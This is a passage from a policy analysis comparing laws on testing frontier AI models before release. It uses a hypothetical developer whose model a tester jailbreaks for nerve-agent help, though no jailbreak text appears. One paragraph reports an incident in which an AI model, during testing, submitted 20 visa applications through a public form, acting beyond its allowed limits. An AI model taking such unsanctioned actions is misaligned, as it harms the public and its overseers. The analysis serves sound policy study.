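An executive order can't create a testing duty as durable as one Congress could write into law. The bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would go further than the order by requiring audits by licensed private verifiers every six months. The draft would also set up a federal testing programme, but developers wouldn't have to take part. It would temporarily displace some state laws.

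Audits every six months would not guarantee a testing window before each release. If verifiers visited Larkfield in April and October, Heron could launch on June 30 without any outsider having tested the finished model. Several important models could appear between two audits. Anthropic alone released Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Audits would be better at checking whether a company follows its own safety plan, protects its weights and reports incidents. A legislature that also wanted outsiders to test models before release would have to tie some of the verifiers' work to each release.

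Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, doesn't mention tests but could affect releases by giving Commerce explicit power to regulate remote access to items under export control. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce doesn't have this power yet. If it passed, a future directive like the one to Anthropic would have a clearer legal basis, at least where the model itself was a controlled item. Commerce could then restrict foreign access to a model after a bad test result, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to run the test.

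### Does "voluntary" mean voluntary?

In June, Larkfield would have had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. The government had just forced a competitor's models offline. On June 26, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with the government. The White House was also publicly pressing Meta to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

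Invented figures make the pressure easier to judge. Suppose Heron would earn Larkfield $10 million a day, and a government review would delay the launch by five days, costing $50 million. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $180 million, before counting customers who never came back. If the shutdown is the only penalty for refusing, cooperating is cheaper once refusal raises the chance of a shutdown by about 28 percentage points. If the review took the full 30 days, the delay would cost $300 million, and the threat of an 18-day shutdown would not be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Voluntary testing is therefore most likely to work when it fits into time the developer would have spent preparing the launch anyway.

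Testers with less leverage have less success. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain's AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and a long record of public findings, so it is unlikely to have been excluded for lack of expertise.

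Voluntary arrangements have advantages. CAISI completed dozens of evaluations and obtained model versions without safeguards while Congress was still discussing drafts. The agreements are also easier to change than a statute when testing methods change. A willing developer may offer more than the legal minimum, whereas a reluctant one may have its lawyers read every request as narrowly as possible.

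But pressure of this kind is unpredictable. Larkfield can't know what result would lead the government to object, how long it would have to wait or where it could appeal. Officials can also treat one company more harshly than another, and without published results outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason was technical or political. A mandatory rule with a fixed period and a stated standard could leave a developer freer than a voluntary programme backed by the threat of a sudden shutdown.

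A duty can also be called mandatory without being binding. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The White House then declared that all AI companies must report and fix such security incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the White House statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A month earlier, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

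Federal testing currently constrains large American companies with closed models the most, because they have the most to lose from a dispute with Washington. It constrains developers that publish their weights much less, because the framework exempts open models and an export directive issued after release couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded. A new president could also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

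## What existing AI laws require before release

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These laws are harder to undo than Trump's order because repealing them requires legislation. None of them requires an outsider to test a model before release or lets an official block the release of a model that does badly in testing. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that would have made it illegal to release a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, and New York replaced its ban with publishing and reporting requirements.

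The nerve-agent jailbreak that a tester finds in Heron on June 20 is a useful test case for each law. Suppose Larkfield, whose three business partners already have the model, still wants to launch on June 30.

### SB 1047 and the bar on dangerous releases

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed its first duties before Larkfield began training Heron. Larkfield would have needed protections against theft, a written safety protocol with a testing procedure, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled, so the duty would have achieved little for an open-weight model after release. The protocol would also have had to describe when Larkfield would shut Heron down, taking into account whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

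More duties applied before anyone used the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Larkfield's staff began using Heron in April, so April would have been the deadline, not June. By then Larkfield had to do the following:

- assess whether Heron was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm"
- record its tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them
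- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to make sure that people could trace Heron's actions back to it

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

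The bill then prohibited using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. This differed from the question in the assessment, because Heron could be capable of helping with a nerve agent and still be legal to release if its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. To judge whether Larkfield had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have helped Larkfield if it kept up with good practice, but it could also have excused poor testing if other developers tested poorly too.

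SB 1047 would not have required anyone to approve a release in advance. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but only to approve regulations, such as changes to the definition of a covered model. Larkfield would have had to submit a signed statement of compliance to the attorney general within 30 days after it first used or released the model. The 30 days in a testing window would instead come before the launch.

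Only the courts could stop a launch. The attorney general could sue for an injunction, but had to learn of the danger in time. In Larkfield's case, the attorney general could have learned of it from the company's own report. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the jailbreak qualified, Larkfield's report would have been due on June 23, a week before launch. Larkfield's lawyers might have argued that the instructions were already available elsewhere, since the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. A worried employee could also have gone to the attorney general, and the bill prohibited retaliation.

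The maximum fine depended on the cost of the computation used to train the model. If that computation cost $150 million at market prices for Heron, the maximum would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The fines applied only where a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, so the injunction was probably the more important remedy for a careless launch that hurt nobody.

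From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had complied. This included complying with the release bar, so an auditor would have had to consider whether Larkfield had released something it shouldn't have, though possibly months after the launch.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating possible national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

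He objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He feared that this would give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face the same strict standards whether it performed basic functions or made critical decisions in a high-risk setting.

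The first objection identifies a real weakness, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if his concern was the combination of a crude threshold with heavy duties. A threshold that covers the wrong company does less harm if that company has to publish a document than if it faces a lawsuit to stop its product.

The second objection is convincing for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend on how the customer uses the model. It is much weaker for weapons, because someone who wanted help with a nerve agent could ask a general chatbot and would not need a system used in a high-risk setting.

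### SB 53 and the duty to publish

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch, relying on transparency to secure safety.

The statute, as archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, decides whether to release a model, and uses outside testers. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It could arguably meet the requirement on outside testers by writing that it hires them when it considers this useful.

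Once Larkfield publishes its framework, it must follow it, because a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. If the framework commits Larkfield to delaying any model whose filter fails against chemical weapons, launching on June 30 is a violation. If it commits Larkfield only to weighing the test results, launching may be legal. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Larkfield can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A court would have to decide whether Larkfield could loosen a promise on June 21 and rely on the change nine days later, before anyone outside the company had seen it.

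The second document is the transparency report, due by the time a model is deployed. In it, a large developer has to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer can report that no outside evaluators were involved. Because giving Heron to three partners counts as deployment, the report is due on June 10, ten days before the tester finds the jailbreak. The statute requires a new report for a substantially modified model but does not expressly require an update when someone finds a new problem. Larkfield would still have to be careful about what it told customers, since the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

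Larkfield also wouldn't have to report the jailbreak to the state, because it doesn't fit any of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident. The attorney general might learn of the problem only from the tester or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who heard about the jailbreak would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

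SB 53 does not prohibit dangerous releases or provide for an injunction to stop one. Its remedy is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Larkfield might earn $10 million a day from Heron, enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation in under two and a half hours. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one would not face it for failing to publish the required basic report, which includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

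The final law requires less of developers than the August 2025 draft did, and it makes less information public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists publication of internal-use assessments among the draft's provisions. Under the final law, developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

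### What SB 53's first year has shown

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and probably changed the paperwork for a typical launch very little. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law also accepts a system card as the transparency report, and the leading companies were already writing those. The main change is that a company now risks a penalty if it stops publishing these documents or ignores its own framework.

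The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. This is a predictable problem with letting companies write the rules they must follow, since ambiguous wording makes violations harder to prove and so benefits the company that wrote it.

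It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. But SB 53 clearly allowed Anthropic's decision not to give Britain's AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, because it lets developers choose their outside testers.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of incidents and employees' reports. Until then, the public can check whether a company has published its documents and whether they are consistent with one another, but not whether the company told the state everything it should have.

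### How New York lost its release bar

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, which was stricter than SB 53. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol with a detailed testing procedure, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or through a crime committed by a model acting on its own.

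Much of this resembled SB 1047. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the bar on deployment would have applied to Heron in April. The bill also covered some distilled models that a count of operations alone would not identify. Developers had to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek an injunction, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

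One clause would have made the bar harder to enforce when a human attacker used the model. The harm would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. In a case about Heron, the tester's June 20 report would have been strong evidence on the last two points.

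Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature replaced its text in 2026. The new version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Developer's own use counts as deployment | Yes | No |
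| Records detailed enough to repeat the tests | Required | Not required |
| Injunction | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new version follows SB 53 closely, requiring developers to publish a framework and a transparency report by the time they release a model. It is somewhat stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in the framework, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The duties apply to the companies that train models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)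 notes that a business that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so a hospital that bought access to Heron would have no duties under the act.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company rather than the model. It lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the details change. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. New York could later use this register to collect safety information, but the filing requirement does not allow the state to refuse a model that failed a test.

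### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside checks on frontier developers. The law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028. The clause on transparency reports sets no later start date, so developers apparently have to publish them from 2027. These reports summarise assessments made under the framework, so the first year's reports might have contained little if California didn't already require frameworks.

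The audits also start in 2028. Each year a large developer must hire a third party with experience of frontier model safety as its auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and a summary.

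This is an audit of the company, and it need not involve testing a model. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and examines its internal controls. If Larkfield's framework includes a two-week test of whether a model will help with chemical weapons, and its staff skip the second week, a good auditor would notice. But if the framework includes only a one-day test and the staff carry it out, the auditor could find full compliance without testing Heron at all.

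The audit also can't stop a particular launch, because the act doesn't make a release wait for it. If Larkfield releases a successor to Heron on June 30, 2028, and its auditor reports every January, the public could learn in February 2029 that Larkfield skipped a test. By then the model might already be obsolete. The audit can still deter skipped tests, because staff who know that someone will read their records have a reason to run them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

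Illinois also planned for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that state officials must designate any federal rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation or audits that are at least equivalent to the state's, and that complying with those rules can then satisfy the matching state duties. If Congress enacted the six-monthly audits in the Great American AI Act, Larkfield might be able to use them to meet Illinois's audit requirement too.

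### How outside checks kept disappearing

Illinois succeeded in requiring outside audits, which other states had drafted but failed to enact. California's SB 1047 included yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. The New York State Senate printed an earlier version of the RAISE bill that also required a yearly third-party audit, but the version that passed did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the requirement was not restored in 2026. CSIS found that California's SB 53 also lost a requirement for outside evaluation before it passed.

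Illinois's SB 315 repeats wording from SB 1047 and the early RAISE bill that requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". But the audit is a weaker check under SB 315, because the auditor mostly checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The two earlier bills required the auditor to check compliance with a section that prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases.

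Other legislatures have considered bills with some of the same requirements. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would require large developers to follow a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. A Massachusetts bill is partly based on SB 1047.

All of these provisions are milder than a testing window. They would have required an outsider to inspect a developer's compliance once a year, but none would have required Larkfield to give an outsider access to Heron before June 30. Legislators who want to require that can borrow the clauses on independence and confidentiality, but would have to write the clause on model access themselves.

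### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computation threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Heron was far over that threshold, so the Commission would have known about it months before June.

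The EU AI Act doesn't specify who must run the tests or for how long. Those details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the Act's requirements and show some other way that they do.

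A developer that signed the safety chapter commits to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model as well as its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that meets the Code's conditions for comparison.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

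Under the first exception, developers don't have to repeat the whole process for every small update. However, the developer, who would like to avoid the delay, makes the first judgement about similarity. The second exception could matter if many companies needed the same few evaluators in the same month.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. An evaluator who started on Heron on June 1 and took 20 business days would finish just before the launch. The figure is a benchmark for thorough work, not a mandatory waiting period, and a developer could justify a shorter test. Anthropic signed the Code before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but AISI had less than 20 business days to test the first and METR had less than that to test the second. Other evaluators or Anthropic's own staff may have had longer,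 so this doesn't prove a breach, but it suggests that the Code has not made 20 business days the norm for every outside tester.

Signatories also commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. Under the Code's normal timetable, the AI Office receives the report by the time of release, but it doesn't have to approve it.

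The Commission's powers over these models have applied since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had $4 billion in revenue, its maximum fine would be $120 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

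If the Commission heard about the nerve-agent jailbreak on June 20, it would have legal tools that no American state has. It probably could not use them within ten days, because it would have to gather information and give reasons that could survive a court challenge. Its power is better suited to taking a dangerous model off the market than to blocking a release at the last minute.

### China

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The measures do not cover research or internal use if no service is offered to the public in mainland China, so Larkfield's staff could have used Heron from April without filing anything.

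TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard later reissued as a national standard, set out what the assessment involves. The developer builds question banks and updates them regularly, and assessors draw samples from them.

| Test in the 2024 standard | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
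| Questions it should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

Because these pass marks are averages, a model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, even if those 15 were the most dangerous in the sample. A fixed bank of plain questions is also a poor way to find a jailbreak like the one in Heron, which depends on a particular phrasing.

The question banks mainly cover other dangers. The standard lists 31 risks, including political content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and unreliable answers. The 2024 version mentions weapons and self-replication as things developers should keep in mind, but sets no pass mark for them. A Chinese developer could therefore meet every numerical requirement without learning whether its model could plan a cyberattack.

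The developer may run the assessment itself or hire someone else. The developer then submits the results, its question bank and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The provincial office reviews the file and can test the service directly before sending the application to the national regulator. A company whose product is built on a model that has already been through this process usually completes a simpler registration with the local office.

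China calls its process "filing", but it works much like a licence, because a developer that opens a covered service to the public without completing it breaks the rules. There is no fixed testing period. The developer waits until officials are satisfied, and they can require changes first. China's system shows that a government can make a large AI industry wait for tests before launch. It provides little evidence on whether such tests reduce catastrophic risk, because the tests don't measure that risk.

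### The laws compared

The table lists what each law requires before a frontier model's release. "Power to block" means a legal power to prevent or reverse a release because of the model's risks.

| Law | Test required | Outside tester | Waiting period | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, before internal use or release | Yearly compliance audit only | None | Yes, by court injunction |
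| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework commits it to | Not required | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Yes, under the developer's own protocol | Not required | None | Yes, by court injunction |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Whatever the developer's framework commits it to | Not required | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever the developer's framework commits it to, from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit only, from 2028 | None | None in the release provisions |
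| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | None; 20 business days is a guide to adequate testing time | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, mainly for content | Officials review and can test | Until officials accept the filing | Yes |

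## Waiting periods and pre-sale tests in other industries

No American AI law makes Larkfield wait for an agency or an outside tester before it launches Heron. For decades, companies in several other industries have had to wait or pass a test first. These rules differ most in what happens if the agency does not respond.

Suppose Larkfield had to file its test results on May 31 and the agency had 30 days to respond. If the law lets companies proceed unless the agency stops them, Larkfield can launch Heron on June 30 even if nobody has read the results, so an overworked agency could let a dangerous product through. If the law requires approval, Larkfield has to wait until the agency grants it, and a backlog could delay even a harmless product.

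| What the company wants to do | What it submits | Who tests | Period | If the agency is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try a new drug in people | Animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | The company | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Complete a large merger | Data on the deal and the businesses | Nobody; officials study the documents | 30 days, longer if officials ask for more | The deal may close |
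| Raise insurance rates in California | A full rate application | Nobody; officials check the figures | 60 days from public notice | The new rate usually counts as approved |
| Make a new chemical (before 2016) | A notice describing the chemical | Federal staff assess the risk | 90 days | Production may begin |
| Make a new chemical (since 2016) | The same | The same | 90 days on paper | Production may not begin |
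| Sell a new car model in California | Emissions test results | The maker, and the state can retest | Until the state certifies it | No sales |
| Run driverless taxis in California | Test data and safety certifications | The company | Until the state grants permits | No service |

### Thirty days before a drug trial

A company that wants to try a new drug in people must first send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications* lists the application's contents, including toxicology results, manufacturing details and the plan for each trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the trial.

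In those 30 days, FDA's specialists read the results of tests the company has already done, and do not test the drug themselves. This limits the rule's value as a precedent for a 30-day AI window, because an evaluator who first gets Heron on day one has to do the testing as well as read the results.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9 percent) on hold within 30 days. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days. Reviewers mostly objected to gaps in the applications. Problems with product quality contributed to 60 of the holds, and seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section. Clinical concerns contributed to 67 holds, but 62 of these involved a plan with weak safeguards, such as no rule for when to stop dosing, rather than harm already seen in patients.

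The rate of holds varies by product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of applications for plant-based drugs were on hold or withdrawn at the end of their first review. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022, a 12-year high, though that total may include holds on trials already under way.

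Even with a hold rate of 9 percent, the wait may have been useful for the other 91 percent of applications. Companies probably prepare more carefully when they know that an expert will read the file, and nobody can count the poor applications that they never sent. But the figures suggest that a short review is good for finding things a company has skipped.

The power to stop a trial also has to work quickly. In its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA responded to a suggestion that most holds on trials should wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. FDA noted that reviewers have little time to decide. If a hold had to wait for an appeal, the trial could start before the appeal was resolved.

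FDA uses the stricter default for one kind of trial, emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent. The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, forbids such a trial until FDA has authorised it in writing. A law on frontier models could similarly let most launches proceed by default but require approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Thirty days before a merger

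Large mergers follow the same default. Both companies file data about the deal, their businesses and their industry with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then typically wait 30 days. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request", which gives them another 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. The deal may then close unless an agency acts to stop it, usually by going to court.

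According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress introduced the waiting period for mergers in 1976 because companies often completed harmful mergers before officials had time to consider them. Even when the government later proved that a merger was illegal, courts were often unwilling to undo it, so the harm continued. A court can at least order a company to sell a factory, but publishing model weights is harder to undo because other people may already have copies.

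Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025. Officials opened an initial investigation into 9.7 percent of those they could examine fully and issued second requests in 2.1 percent. The two agencies took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies were not required to report. The screening uses a small staff efficiently, since most companies wait only a month and officials spend most of their effort on a few dozen cases.

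Merger review also shows what happens when filings surge. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the number of reported deals more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, while the share that drew a second request fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or officials may have been too busy to investigate as large a share. If officials were too busy, the companies would have had no reason to complain, and the public would have had no easy way to notice.

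### Sixty days for an insurance rate

California applies a more elaborate version of this rule to insurance prices. Before voters passed Proposition 103, insurers did not have to file their rates with the state, according to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *Proposition 103 Fact Sheet* (2023). Since then, an insurer that wants to change its rates has had to submit a complete application and prove that the change is justified.

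The state's insurance commissioner then notifies the public. Under the insurance code, as published by FindLaw, the rate counts as approved 60 days later unless the commissioner calls a hearing. A consumer can request a hearing within 45 days, and the commissioner must grant a timely request if the insurer wants to raise a personal rate by more than 7 percent. The review also has an outer limit of 180 days from the day the commissioner receives the application, although a hearing or a lawsuit can extend it.

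The consumer's right to ask for a hearing has no counterpart in the drug or merger rules. With it, the state doesn't depend entirely on its own staff to spot a bad filing. Copying it for frontier models would be awkward, because consumers can inspect rate applications, but publishing a full account of how a tester got nerve-agent instructions out of Heron would be dangerous. A legislature could instead give the right to a few outside experts with access to the confidential file.

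A legal deadline can also take a long time to be implemented. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Prop 103’s Approach to Insurance Regulation*, which is critical of Proposition 103, notes that opponents immediately challenged it in court and that California fully implemented some provisions only years later.

### When chemicals switched from one rule to the other

New chemicals offer the best evidence on whether a product should be allowed by default when the regulator hasn't acted, because Congress changed that default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since then, it has had to wait until EPA makes a formal decision about the risk and puts any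 necessary restrictions in place.

According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency used to issue a decision on about 20 percent of new chemicals and drop the rest from review, which let them go to market. It must now decide on all of them, which means roughly five times as many decisions. But GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level for six years after the change.

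Typically, fewer than 10 percent of the new chemicals reviews that EPA completed from 2017 to 2022 took 90 days or less. Between 53 and 90 percent took more than 180 days, depending on the year. A tenth of the notices EPA received in 2018 were still pending in May 2022. By then, the new chemicals division had only two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a substance could make people ill.

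EPA disputes that it missed most of these deadlines, because companies can agree to pause the clock and almost always do. They have little choice, since they can't start production without a decision and a rushed one might go against them. A statutory deadline therefore gives applicants little protection if the agency can keep asking for more time and a missed deadline never counts as approval.

Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts EPA's backlog of new-chemical reviews, including requests for exemptions, at 571 on June 1, 2026, down only slightly from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counts 416 of 453 new chemicals under review as past the 90 days and 307 as past a year. In some sign of improvement, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the 18 decisions EPA made in fiscal year 2025 on notices from that year took under six months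 on average. But those are almost by definition the quickest cases, because a slow review of a 2025 notice would not yet have finished.

The approval rule has led to many more restrictions than bans. From June 2016 to April 2025, EPA completed 2,267 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 |
| Barred, at least until the company did more testing | 23 |
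| Withdrawn by the company | 466 |

A court later overturned nine of the 23 orders barring a chemical. More than half of the chemicals EPA decided on went to market with conditions, such as production limits. Under the old rule, some of them might have had no conditions. Getting these conditions in place is the main benefit of requiring approval, and counts of delayed cases leave it out.

Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so delays can prolong people's exposure to the older ones. An environmental group replied that the law exists to ensure a thorough evaluation and that speed is the wrong measure of success. Both arguments apply to AI. Delaying Heron's release protects nobody if customers keep using an older model with weaker safeguards, but approving Heron quickly does little good if nobody has examined it.

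House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for EPA to take extra time, according to *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026). A tighter deadline alone would not give EPA more toxicologists, so it would probably lead to either less careful decisions or more lawsuits.

### What each default requires

An agency that works under "may proceed unless stopped" needs complete filings, staff who can sort them within days, and the power to stop a company before the period ends, but it doesn't have to study every case in depth. An agency that works under "may not proceed until approved" needs enough specialists to decide every case, funding that grows with the number of applications, and guidance that tells companies what to submit. EPA lacked all of these in 2016. It told GAO that companies often sent information late, which meant redoing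 the risk assessment and could add months to a review.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the queue should be. If applications arrive at a steady rate, the average number under review is

applications per year × length of a review in years.

EPA has recently received about 200 full notices a year. If each took 90 days, it would have about 49 under review at a time. On April 1, 2025, it had 427, and it was waiting for companies to respond on 136 of them.

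Frontier models would form a much shorter queue. Projections imply about 32 new models above 10^25 operations in 2026, so with 30-day reviews an agency would have fewer than three under review at a time, on average. Even the approval rule would be workable at that volume if the agency had enough good evaluators. But launches tend to cluster, each model needs much more expert work than a typical chemical, and few people can do that work. An agency with one capable team could fall behind if two models launched in the same week.

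### California's emissions tests and the federal waiver

A carmaker needs a certificate from the California Air Resources Board before it can sell a new model in the state. The maker runs sample vehicles through a standard driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory, measures the exhaust and submits the results. The board can repeat the test. If the board does not respond, the maker still cannot sell the model.

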